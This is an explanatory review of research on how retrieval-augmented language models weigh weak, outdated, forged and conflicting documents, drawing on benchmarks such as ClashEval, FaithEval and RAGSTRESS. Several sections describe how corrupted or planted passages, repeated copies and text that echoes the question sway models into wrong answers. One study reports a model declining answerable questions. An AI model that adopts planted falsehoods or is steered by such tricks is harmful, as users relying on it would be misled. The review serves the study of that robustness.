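# How language models handle weak and conflicting sources when answering from retrieved documents

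## How a model answers from retrieved documents, and what weighing a source means

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Much of what a model can tell a user is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. It goes out of date, leaves out private and obscure material, and makes statements hard to trace to their sources. Many systems therefore fetch documents relevant to a question, from a company's files or the open web, and add them to the model's input before it answers. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

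Some retrieved documents will be unreliable. A web page may be ten years old, or five news stories may repeat the same mistaken report. A careful reader allows for this. Whether a model can do the same depends partly on how the system produces an answer from the documents.

### From a collection of documents to an answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name and the basic design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A small neural network then turned each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers. The network was trained to produce similar lists for a question and a passage that answers it. The 21 million embeddings form the index.

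A second network turns each question into a list of numbers of the same length. The system multiplies this list with a passage's list, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A higher total means a better match. The system joins each of the best few passages (five or ten during training) to the question, and a generator, in this case a model with 400 million parameters, writes the answer from the combined text. On Natural Questions, a standard test set, the system matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for a model with 11 billion parameters that answered from memory alone.

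The formula behind one version of the system shows what a document's influence depended on. For a question x, a possible answer y and retrieved passages z:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The term p(y | x, z) is the probability that the generator writes y after reading passage z. The term p(z | x) is the weight of that passage in the final answer, and it depends only on how well the passage matches the question. A passage from a careful article and one from a vandalised article get the same weight if they match equally well. This simplification was tolerable when Wikipedia was the only source.

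Later systems mostly drop the sum. They place all the passages one after another in the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer. A typical tutorial from LangChain, a programming library for building such systems, splits pages into pieces of 1,000 characters that overlap by 200, and passes the model the two pieces most similar to the query. Some systems add a reranker, another model that sorts the shortlist again. After that, no component assigns a weight to each document, so any weighing of sources that does occur happens inside the language model as it writes.

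### Retrieval finds relevant text, true or not

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) points out that standard pipelines rank documents by similarity of meaning alone, without regard to where they came from. This ranking might still give some protection against falsehood, because developers now build many embedding models from large language models, and some of the facts those models have learned could carry over.

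Retrievers keep very little of the factual knowledge in the language models they are built from. In *Fact or Facsimile?*, Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) gave the same multiple-choice test to 12 retrievers and rerankers and to the language models underlying them. Each item had an opening statement and four continuations, one true and three with a single detail altered. The language models, scored by which continuation they found most probable, were typically right 60 to 70% of the time. The retrievers, scored by which continuation was most similar to the opening, were mostly right 25 to 35% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 reword the true continuations to resemble the opening as little as possible, and retested two systems on items they had previously got right. Their accuracy on those items fell to about 30%.

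The comparison is a somewhat unfair test, since retrievers weren't designed to choose among four nearly identical sentences, but they do have to make such choices in practice. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gives the example of a drug database with three entries on the same cancer drug, from trials in different years, that differ little except in the trial and the measured value (10, 20 or 50 nanomolar). The embeddings of such entries have a similarity above 0.97, where 1 means they point in the same direction. In a test with 40 such documents in ten groups of four, retrieval ranked the right one first 20% of the time, slightly worse than picking one of the four at random.

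Adding a checking step does not necessarily help, because the check may measure relevance again. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system in which a small model scores each retrieved document for relevance to the question. If every score is low, the system discards the documents and searches the web. A page that answers the question directly but wrongly could pass with a high score.

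Web search rankings can carry some judgement of a page's worth, because a link to a page is a rough sign of confidence in it. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), a survey of how people guard against misinformation, describes how Google's ranking can count the links to a page and give more weight to links from important sites. A model that searches the web may benefit a little from this judgement, but a model that searches an index of a company's own files does not.

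### What the model can see of a source

To discount a weak source, a model needs some sign of what the source is. How much information about a source reaches the model depends on choices that developers may make without thinking about credibility. The LangChain tutorial with the 1,000-character pieces puts a line marked "Source" above each passage, with whatever information the system stored about the page. Another LangChain tutorial returns just the text of the passages, so a model in a system built that way has only the wording to judge a source by.

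Libraries also differ in what they give the model by default. LangChain's *create_stuff_documents_chain*, an older function for placing documents in a prompt, includes only the page text unless the developer asks for more. LlamaIndex, a rival library, adds the details stored with each document to both the text for the embedding and the text for the model, according to its guide *Defining and Customizing Documents*, though those details may be only a file name.

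Commercial web search gives the model somewhat more information about each source. According to *Web search tool*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, each search result includes the page's address, title and content, and the date it was last updated. The results have no field for author or reliability, although developers can restrict searches to approved sites or block particular ones. Web search in Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud business AWS, supplies a title, an address and a snippet of the text.

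The model often receives a page's address and title, sometimes its date, and its author only if the text names one. It can infer a lot about a source from a famous address but almost nothing from an unfamiliar one. Splitting the page into pieces can remove more context. If the words "this is a work of satire" appear at the end of an article, they may end up in a different piece from the claim that the search picks out.

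### What can be wrong with a document

"Bad evidence" covers several different faults. Suppose someone asks whether the bridge in a small town is open to cars.

| Kind of evidence | What is wrong with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | It has no bearing on the question | A page about the bridge's architect |
| Insufficient | It bears on the question but does not settle it | A notice that the council will decide on Tuesday |
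| Outdated | It was true once | A page from before the bridge closed |
| False | The author made a mistake | A blogger who misread the council's notice |
| Fictional or satirical | The author never meant it as fact | A spoof in which the council sells the bridge |
| Fabricated | Someone made it up in order to mislead | A forged council notice |
| Copies of one report | Several documents amount to a single piece of evidence | Six sites that reprint one agency story |

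These faults show up in different ways. A reader can spot an irrelevant or insufficient page from its text. An outdated page may be flawless apart from its date, and a good forgery may look more official than the real notice. Copies may each be sound on their own, with the fault appearing only when somebody compares them. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* notes that even irrelevant pages can mislead the generator badly enough to make its answers worse than with no retrieval.

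A contradiction is often the sign of a bad document, and it matters what the document contradicts. If the model learned in training that a bridge is open and a retrieved page states that it is closed, the page conflicts with the model's parametric knowledge. If one retrieved page states that the bridge is open and another states that it is closed, the conflict is between documents. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) traces conflicts between documents to ambiguous names, outdated pages, and false or misleading information. When two bridges share a name, both pages can be right.

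Researchers have to study conflicts between documents separately from conflicts between a document and a model's parametric knowledge. When a model gives an answer from its parametric knowledge that contradicts a page, an observer cannot easily tell whether it discounted the source or would have given that answer whatever the page contained. Models also still use parametric knowledge when they have retrieved documents. Lewis and colleagues' system answered 11.8% of Natural Questions items correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. To isolate conflicts between documents, Schuster and colleagues therefore used fictional people, buildings and organisations, about which a model should have learned nothing.

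### How far a source should move the answer

A model is credulous if it believes a source more than it should, and in simple cases probability theory can tell us how much it should. Suppose the bridge is either open or closed, and both start out equally likely. A source that is right with probability r will report "open" with probability r if the bridge is open, and with probability 1 − r if it is closed. By Bayes' rule, a report of "open" multiplies the odds that the bridge is open by the ratio of those two probabilities, r/(1 − r).

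A source with r = 0.9 multiplies the odds by 9, and one with r = 0.6 multiplies them by 1.5. A source that is right half the time (r = 0.5) multiplies them by 1, which leaves them unchanged. A source that is wrong more often than right is evidence against what it reports.

Suppose the town's engineer, with r = 0.9, reports that the bridge is open, while three residents, each with r = 0.6, post that it is closed. If each resident went to look, their factors multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375. The odds are then 9 to 3.375 in favour of "open", a probability of 73%. If two of the residents merely repeated the third's post, the three posts count as one observation. The odds become 9 to 1.5, and the probability that the bridge is open rises to 86%. A system that only counts documents would answer "closed" in both cases, by three to one.

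Six independent residents would outweigh the engineer, but five would not, since five give a factor of about 7.6 and six give 11.4. Copies would not outweigh the engineer, however many there were. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) call a messenger who passes on a record without adding an observation a "relay", and their tests of language models separate the number of people reporting from the number of original records. Sperber and colleagues make the same point about people, arguing that wide agreement on an idea is a good reason to accept it only if those who share it reached it independently.

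The arithmetic rests on assumptions that real documents often break:

- The prior odds are even. If the model had good grounds from training to put the odds at 4 to 1 on "closed", the engineer and three independent residents would leave "open" at 40%. This is where parametric knowledge enters, and it means that holding out against a page can be the right response.
- Somebody knows r. In practice the model has to guess it from an address or a title, unless the builders of the system have estimated it beforehand.
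- The source errs equally often in both directions. A website that reports "open" every day of the year is right whenever the bridge is open, and tells the reader nothing.
- Independent sources make independent mistakes. Three residents who went to look but read the same misleading sign fall somewhere between three observations and one, and the answer falls between 73% and 86%.
- Copies are exact and nobody checked them. A newspaper that rings the council before reprinting a story does add evidence. A careless relay subtracts some: if it turns the engineer's report into its opposite one time in ten, the version that arrives is right 82% of the time, and its factor drops from 9 to about 4.6.
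- The search did not favour one answer. A query worded "bridge closed" may pull in pages about closures and leave out the rest.

It would be unreasonable to mark a model down for answering 70% instead of 73%. (Whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right is a separate question, called calibration.) But the calculation does show which way an answer should move. A better record for one source should move the answer towards that source, and another copy of the same report should not change it. Experiments can test this even when the correct answer is unknown. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, swap the track records of two disagreeing sources, hold everything else fixed, and measure how often the model's choice changes.

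### Judging the source, judging the content

The engineer's r is a judgement about a source, but a reader can also judge the source's claims. Sperber and colleagues use the term epistemic vigilance for the mental mechanisms that protect people from misinformation. They divide it in the same way, into vigilance about whom to believe and vigilance about what to believe.

On their account, a reliable informant needs competence, meaning that she has the facts, and benevolence, meaning that she intends to share them. Both vary with the topic and the occasion. They give the example of Joan, whom one can trust on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. In the table above, the blogger's mistake is a failure of competence and the forged notice is a failure of benevolence. The difference matters in practice because a forger shapes the page to get past a sceptical reader, which a mistaken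 author usually doesn't do.

People can check a claim's content without knowing who wrote it. They can accept a valid proof even from a known liar, and reject a contradiction whoever states it. Most claims lie in between, and people test those against what they already believe. When a claim conflicts with a belief, they can dismiss the claim because the source is poor, as with a drunk who reports a white elephant round the corner, or correct the belief because the source is in a position to know. If they are confident in both the source and the belief, they have to revise their view of one of them. A model has the same options when a retrieved page contradicts its parametric knowledge. But checking content only catches claims that conflict with something the model has stored or read. For a recent event or an obscure firm, the model may have nothing to compare the claim with, and then it can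 judge the claim only by its source.

People are uneven at weighing sources themselves, so human behaviour is not the standard here. Sperber and colleagues review experiments in which the psychologist Daniel Gilbert had people learn made-up statements about Hopi words, with a signal marking each as true or false. Those distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, which Gilbert took as evidence that people believe first and check afterwards. The effect disappeared when later experimenters used statements whose falsity would matter to the listener. Sperber and colleagues also suspect that people overlook copying when a claim spreads through a whole population, even if they would notice it among a few acquaintances.

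Vigilance, they write, is the opposite of blind trust, not of trust. Pedestrians in a crowd can walk close together without fear partly because they all watch one another's paths. A model that believed nothing it retrieved would not be vigilant in this sense. In the bridge example, it would treat every source as a coin toss, stay at 50%, and reject an answer that the evidence supports at 73% or 86%. It would also score very well on a test made up only of counterfactual passages, which are retrieved passages that support a wrong answer. A fair test has to include gold passages, which support the right answer, and check that the model still uses them. The useful ability is selective discernment, which means giving less weight to weak evidence without also giving less to sound evidence. Sometimes it will lead to abstention, where the model declines to answer. If one resident with r = 0.6 reports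 that the bridge is open, another with the same record reports that it is closed, and there is no other evidence, the odds are even and declining is correct.

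## When a document contradicts what the model learned in training

What a model learns in training has gaps and goes out of date, so the model should give up its own answer when a better-informed page contradicts it. But a model that readily defers to retrieved pages will also give up correct answers when a page is wrong.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for adults with agitation. Without a document, the model answered 20 mg. With the drug reference page used to write the question in its context, it answered 30 mg, the figure on the page. The researchers then changed that figure. When the page gave 45 mg, the model answered 45 mg, which would be a worse error than its original answer if a patient acted on it. When the page gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, the model still answered 20 mg.

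Deferring to retrieved documents improves accuracy when the documents are good. Across the whole test, GPT-4o was right 46.7% of the time from memory and 94.1% of the time with the correct page. On news stories from March 2024, its accuracy rose from 8.8% to 97.1%. A good document can also help the model correct a user's mistake. In *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark built on documents that change over time, some questions contained a false value. From memory, the model accepted that value 65% of the time and gave the right one 14% of the time. With the correct document, it gave the right value 66% of the time.

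When a page on the open web contradicts a model's memory, it is hard to predict which is right. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites a test by Wang and colleagues (2025) with a commercial search engine, in which the model's memory was right in 47.4% of conflicts. Always trusting the document would have failed about half the time, as would always trusting memory.

### How often models adopt the error

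ClashEval tested six models on 1,294 questions that GPT-4o wrote from drug reference pages, Associated Press stories and Wikipedia articles. The models answered each question from memory, then again with the source page, either intact or with its answer altered. To alter the answers, the researchers multiplied quantities by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with similar, invented or comical ones.

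The most informative cases are those where exactly one side was right:

| Model (2024 versions) | Adopted the page's wrong answer when its own was right | Adopted the page's right answer when its own was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

The paper's headline figure, that models override their own correct knowledge over 60% of the time, fits only the two OpenAI models. Claude Opus did so half as often, yet it used correct pages as often as GPT-4o. Claude Opus was therefore selective about which pages it trusted, since a model that distrusted all documents would also have used correct pages less often.

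In general, the further a page's answer lay from the model's own, the less often the model adopted it. When asked where a man named Ivan Rybovalov was born, GPT-4o answered Kharkiv from memory, though the right answer is Simferopol. It accepted a page altered to give Sevastopol, another city in Crimea, but answered Simferopol when the page gave "Simpsonsopolis". This tendency offers limited protection because many real errors are small, such as last year's dose or the neighbouring town.

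Wu and colleagues also found that models with higher confidence in their own answers adopted the page's answer less often, which is desirable, but the effect was modest. They measured confidence by the probability a model gave to the words of its own answer. A ten-point rise in confidence lowered adoption by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

The researchers also used that confidence to choose between the answers a model gave with and without the page. They ranked each answer's probability against those of other answers given under the same condition, then kept the answer that ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% and cut the rate at which it adopted the page's errors by about two thirds. However, the rate at which it kept a wrong answer despite a correct page rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

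Newer models can be just as likely to follow a contradicting document. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed one contradicting sentence before each of 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. The rates dropped to 85.1% and 84.0% when the models gave their own answer first and saw the contradiction in the next turn. In that setup, all five models tested followed the sentence clearly less often for well-known facts than for obscure ones. When the models had not answered first, four of the five followed it almost regardless of how famous the subject was.

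### When repeating a false document is the right answer

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) scores the same kind of behaviour the opposite way. It uses about 1,000 school science questions, each paired with a long passage that a language model wrote in support of a wrong option. For a question about why a tree branch floats on water, the passage describes the magnetic properties of wood, and the model being tested scores a point only if it answers that wood is magnetic.

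GPT-4o answered 96.3% of these questions correctly without a passage. With the passages, it gave the answer they supported only 47.5% of the time. The passages were clear enough, since people found the supported answer 95% of the time on a sample. Ming and colleagues count the shortfall as a failure of faithfulness. By ClashEval's standard, any unsupported answers that were scientifically correct would be successes.

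The two tests reward opposite behaviour because they define a correct answer differently. FaithEval's prompt tells the model to use only the information in the context, so the correct answer is whatever the passage supports, while ClashEval scores answers on whether they are true. Users need both at different times. A tenant who asks what notice period a contract sets needs the figure in the contract, even if the law has since changed, but a nurse who asks for a maximum dose needs the real one. A model that copied every document would get full marks on FaithEval's false passages and fail every altered page in ClashEval. So a high faithfulness score is no evidence that a model will catch errors, and a well-informed model may even score lower because it has more knowledge to rely on instead of the passage.

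Instructions can determine whether a model answers from the document or from its own knowledge. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, models told to answer only from the document followed the false sentence nearly every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. Most users give neither instruction, so their questions don't specify which source the model should use.

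Telling a model to answer only from retrieved documents can stop it from answering questions it would otherwise get right, even when every document is true. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model under this instruction. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model named the San Francisco 49ers without documents but replied "Not enough information" with them. It declined to answer in all 147 cases where it received three true but off-topic passages. Its accuracy was about six points lower with clean retrieved documents than with none, although the two conditions required different instructions.

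A model could satisfy both standards by reporting what the document states and adding that it conflicts with other knowledge. Current models often leave out the second part. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B on questions that all five could answer reliably from memory. Each question came with a document arguing for a wrong answer, and the models had to justify their choice in a few sentences. About a third of the justifications mentioned a conflict. The models usually adopted the document's answer, though GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own more often than the others. They mostly rejected the passages taken from FaithEval, but claims such as wood being magnetic are easy to spot, so rejecting them is weak evidence that a model would reject a plausible mistake.

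### Which corruptions do the most damage

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, compared several kinds of damage under the same conditions. They turned the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic subjects, into short reference articles. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, then wrote twelve corrupted versions of each article, using four kinds of corruption at three levels of severity:

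- Factual corruption replaces the correct answer with a wrong option.
- Contradiction leaves the correct answer in place and adds a statement that another option is correct.
- A numeric typo drops, adds or swaps a digit in the correct answer but keeps its letter.
- Relevance poisoning adds two or three off-topic sentences and keeps the correct answer.

Five models answered 700 questions in each condition, with five retrieved articles per question. The prompt was neutral, with no warning that the articles might be wrong. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three severity levels.

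| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 86.7 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean articles | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Factual corruption | 52.2 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Contradiction | 51.0 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Numeric typo | 92.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Relevance poisoning | 98.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |

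The models score almost the same when the retrieved articles are unaltered. When facts in the articles are corrupted, the models' scores diverge, and all of them do worse than with no retrieval. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 4 points lower than it does from memory, and Qwen3-32B scores 53 points lower. Qwen scored higher than Claude without documents, so its larger drop was not due to a lack of knowledge. Giving the right answer when a document contradicts it is a separate ability from knowing it.

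In the contradiction condition, where the article still contains the right answer, Opus scored about 11 points higher than it did from memory. Claude Sonnet 4, however, did no better than when the right answer was missing.

A model could score well on the two mild corruptions by copying the letter of the correct answer, without discarding anything. The articles with off-topic sentences leave the correct answer intact, and even those with typos keep its letter. These results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem for Yang and colleagues' suggestion that off-topic content is easier to discard than fluent misinformation.

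The severity of a factual corruption made little difference. The subtle and obvious versions differed by at most 4 points for every model, whereas in ClashEval the size of an alteration mattered a good deal. One likely reason is that even the "obvious" errors in this test are the exam's own wrong options, which the examiners wrote to be tempting. With contradictions, four of the five models did worse on moderate ones than on either extreme, and Sonnet 4 fell to 41.1%. Haiku assigned the severity levels and no person checked them, so this pattern may come from how it wrote the texts.

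The articles are also unusually persuasive, because each one states which option is correct and attributes this to authoritative references. Ordinary web pages rarely address a question so directly, so the percentages are better for comparing models and types of corruption than for predicting how often a real system will fail. Models did better when the database mixed clean and corrupted versions of the articles. Accuracy then ranged from 74.7% for Llama to 95.0% for Opus, even though about 79% of the retrieved articles were corrupted in some way.

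### Ordinary passages can displace knowledge too

Smaller, messier experiments suggest that false information may not explain every lost answer. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and kept those that a model could answer from memory, which left 74 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o then answered these again with three passages, of which none, one, two or all three were false.

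| False passages out of three | GPT-4o: share of known answers lost | Llama 3.1 8B: share of known answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

In the first row, GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 correct answers with no false passage present, and 42 with three false passages. Yigit-Sert's "clean" passages were paragraphs that an automatic search of Wikipedia had ranked highly, and nobody had checked that they contained the answer. In ClashEval and RAGSTRESS, the clean page always contained the answer, and accuracy was far higher. The most likely explanation is that many of Yigit-Sert's clean passages were on topic but unhelpful, and the models relied on them anyway.

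With so few questions, neighbouring rows differ by only a handful of answers, and both models are old. Still, the result fits with others, including one from Cheng and colleagues (2024), cited by Jeripity Venkata, who found that irrelevant text made models disregard a stored answer in more than 60% of cases. A misleading passage can also lead a model to a wrong answer other than the one planted in it. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) examined 2,350 answers that three small models gave after reading a misleading passage. The models repeated the planted answer in 59.6% of them, gave some other wrong answer in 36.2%, and recovered the right answer from memory in only 4.3%.

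### What a model can and cannot catch from its own knowledge

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested what happens when a model has no stored knowledge to check a claim against. For each of 3,629 questions about world events, they wrote a true passage and a false one in the same news style, with no source attached. In the basic prompt, they warned the model that the passage might be incorrect and asked for the answer it believed.

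GPT-5.1 gave the false passage's answer 43% of the time for events between January 2020 and April 2024, before the models' training cutoffs, and 92% of the time for events after its cutoff. The other four models tested on both periods also gave the false answer more often for the later events, with rates of 34% to 82% for the earlier period and 81% to 94% for the later one. Even among the older events, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer less often when it had the right one in memory (33%) than when it did not (76%).

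On the newer events, the models hardly distinguished true passages from false ones. GPT-5.1 gave the true passage's answer 87% of the time and the false passage's answer slightly more often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most cautious model, but it adopted true and false answers at the same rate, 71.6%.

A careful person might have done little better with an unsigned, well-written passage about an unfamiliar event. If most pages are accurate, accepting a claim from such a passage is usually reasonable, as long as the answer makes clear that it rests on one unchecked page.

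Models often miss plausible errors even on familiar subjects. Luo and colleagues had five models rate how well each false document fitted established knowledge, then asked the same models to use the documents in tasks such as updating a hospital protocol. The models flagged a conflict nearly every time for the least plausible documents, but only about a quarter of the time for the most plausible ones, whose errors users are also least likely to notice.

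Stored knowledge can also be out of date. A true report of a recent change contradicts it just as a false report does, so a model that favors its stored knowledge will reject both. *Don't Pick a Winner* describes this problem when a database is current and the model is not. It recommends setting the prior trust in the context at 0.9 or higher where the context is usually newer and more authoritative. To tell a recent change from a mistake, the model needs information from outside its weights, such as the date of the page or an independent second report.

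## What decides the answer when documents disagree with each other

A search usually returns several pages, which may contradict each other and what the model learned in training. In the odds calculation for the bridge, all that mattered about the reports was how reliable each source was and whether the reports were independent. Language models also respond to features that have little to do with either, such as how closely a page matches the question and how often a claim appears in the context.

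### Relevance and style

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) is an early test of how models choose between conflicting passages from real web pages. GPT-4 wrote contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The researchers searched Google for pages on both sides and kept the passage from each page that best matched the question. They gave a model one "yes" passage and one "no" passage and told it to answer only from those. They paired each passage with at least five opposing passages, in both orders, and calculated its win rate, which is the share of pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer.

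The five models were LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna, WizardLM, Claude Instant and GPT-4, all from 2023. For every model except GPT-4, a passage's win rate rose strongly with its similarity to the question, measured with embeddings, as in a retriever. Readability and variety of vocabulary made no difference.

A correlation like this could have other causes, so Wan and colleagues also edited the passages. They put "The following text is about the question:" at the top, followed by the question. This adds no evidence, but it raised win rates substantially. Adding scientific references or extra information, or making the tone more objective, either made no difference or lowered win rates, compared with a control edit that added "Thanks for reading!" at the end.

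Wan and colleagues note that people, by contrast, do consider such features when they judge a web page. However, a language model wrote the edits, so the added references were not evidence that anyone had checked the claim, and ignoring them was not necessarily a mistake. The effect of relevance is more worrying, since any site owner can add a sentence that repeats the question.

When the models rated how convincing individual passages were on a scale from 1 to 5, the ratings had little relation to the win rates.

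The passages came without an address, date or author, so the experiment could not show whether a model would favour a better source. Later researchers added names to the documents and varied how many documents supported each side.

### Named sources and popularity

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model two tables about the same fictional person, building or organisation. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions.

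It made this choice first with unsigned tables and then with an invented source above each one. The sources were government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users. The measure of source preference is the change in the model's answer once it sees the names:

SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

C is the context with two tables without named sources, and C′ is the same context with the sources added. P(A | C) is the probability that the model chooses the version in table A. If that probability is 50% without sources, and 62% when table A is attributed to a civil registry and table B to a social media user, the source preference is 12 percentage points in favour of the registry. Subtracting P(A | C) from P(A | C′) removes any preference for table A unrelated to its source. Schuster and colleagues averaged the result over 7,440 pairs of tables, each shown in both orders.

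All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". Eleven favoured both kinds of institution (government and newspapers) over both kinds of individual (private individuals and social media users). Government ranked first overall and newspapers second. All the models also tended to favour the newspaper with the larger circulation and the account with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only weak effects.

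It makes sense to favour a civil registry for a date of birth, but popularity is a poorer guide, since someone with many followers may know nothing about the subject. Source names are also just text in the model's context, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed origin changes how much weight a model gives to evidence even when nothing confirms the claim. A forged notice could therefore be given more weight if it carried the registry's name.

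Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model stated a preference for the same source it favoured when answering, and the stated preference was stronger. In 38, the model clearly favoured one source when answering but stated a clear preference for the other.

When two equally plausible tables conflict and neither names its source, the right response is to abstain. Few models did so when given the option "Can't be answered". Eight of the 13 gave it less than 10% probability on average, and only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than half (59%). Naming the sources changed these figures little for most models.

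### Repetition

The preference for institutions was easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media users who made the opposite claim, and arranged the users' side in three ways:

| Social media side | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |
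| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 points |

Every model chose the social media answer in the first and third arrangements, but kept the government agency's answer in the second. The first two arrangements contain the same evidence, two users who agree, yet the shift was more than five times as large when the text appeared twice, so the models responded mainly to the extra copy.

Telling the models to assess each source and disregard repetition weakened the effect, but in most cases did not restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a copy of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models. The original model, the teacher, received each pair of tables once. The copy, the student, received the same pair with one table repeated, and training pushed its answer probabilities towards the teacher's. Training also kept the student close to the teacher when nothing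 was repeated.

The researchers trained the student with newspapers and private individuals as sources, then tested it with government agencies and social media users, using a prompt that told it to consider credibility. Showing an unsigned table twice against a government table shifted the original model's preference by 45.9 points and the student's by 9.6, a reduction of 79.2%. When neither table was repeated, the student kept 72.5% of the original model's preference for the government table.

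The repeated tables were identical, and Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that simple software could have removed the duplicates. They do not know whether the method works in more realistic settings. A model that has learned to ignore a second matching table may also wrongly ignore a second, independent source that agrees with the first.

Copies on the web often have different wording, which makes them harder to remove. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) collected 15,058 web documents on 1,635 contested questions, recorded the answer each model gave from memory, then added opposing documents until the answer changed. The added documents were either different pages or rewordings of a single page.

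| Model | Changed its answer: different pages | Changed its answer: one page reworded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

For Llama 3.1 70B, different pages worked better than rewordings when there were only one or two documents, but rewordings overtook them as more were added. The setup may explain part of the difference, because the collection has fewer than five pages per side on average, while GPT-4o could produce as many rewordings as the test needed. Still, an earlier study, *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024), similarly found that restating a claim in other words made models more likely to give up a remembered answer than adding detail did.

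Repetition mattered less, and models changed their answers less often, when the context already contained a page on each side. In that case, Llama 3.1 70B responded more to different pages than to rewordings, while some of the smaller models still responded more to rewordings. Naphade suggests that systems should deliberately retrieve dissenting pages, although this would help only if the dissent is sound.

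Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested the effect of the number of copies separately from the effects of the number of outlets and the wording. They showed four models news reports from invented outlets and asked whether claims about invented people were true. No report contradicted the claim. The table gives the percentage of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

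| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Ten copies from ten outlets | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |
| Three outlets, different wording | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three copies, with a note that they reprint one story | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |

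Each model should have accepted the copies about as often as it accepted a single report. The two small models accepted them far more often when they came from three outlets, and the note made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost everything after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rose from 64% to 76%, which could be chance, but it reached 100% with different wording.

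The note had too strong an effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With it, the model accepted none of the false claims, though it had accepted 64% of them based on one unlabelled report. It also rejected all the true claims about invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story, rather than just an instruction to count three reports as one. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) describes a similar side effect, in which an instruction about copies can also weaken evidence that is not a copy.

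When Metales and colleagues attributed the three identical reports to well-known outlets (Reuters, AP and BBC News), phi4's acceptance fell from 90% to 55% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 76% to 50%. The researchers suggest that identical text from three rival agencies may look suspicious.

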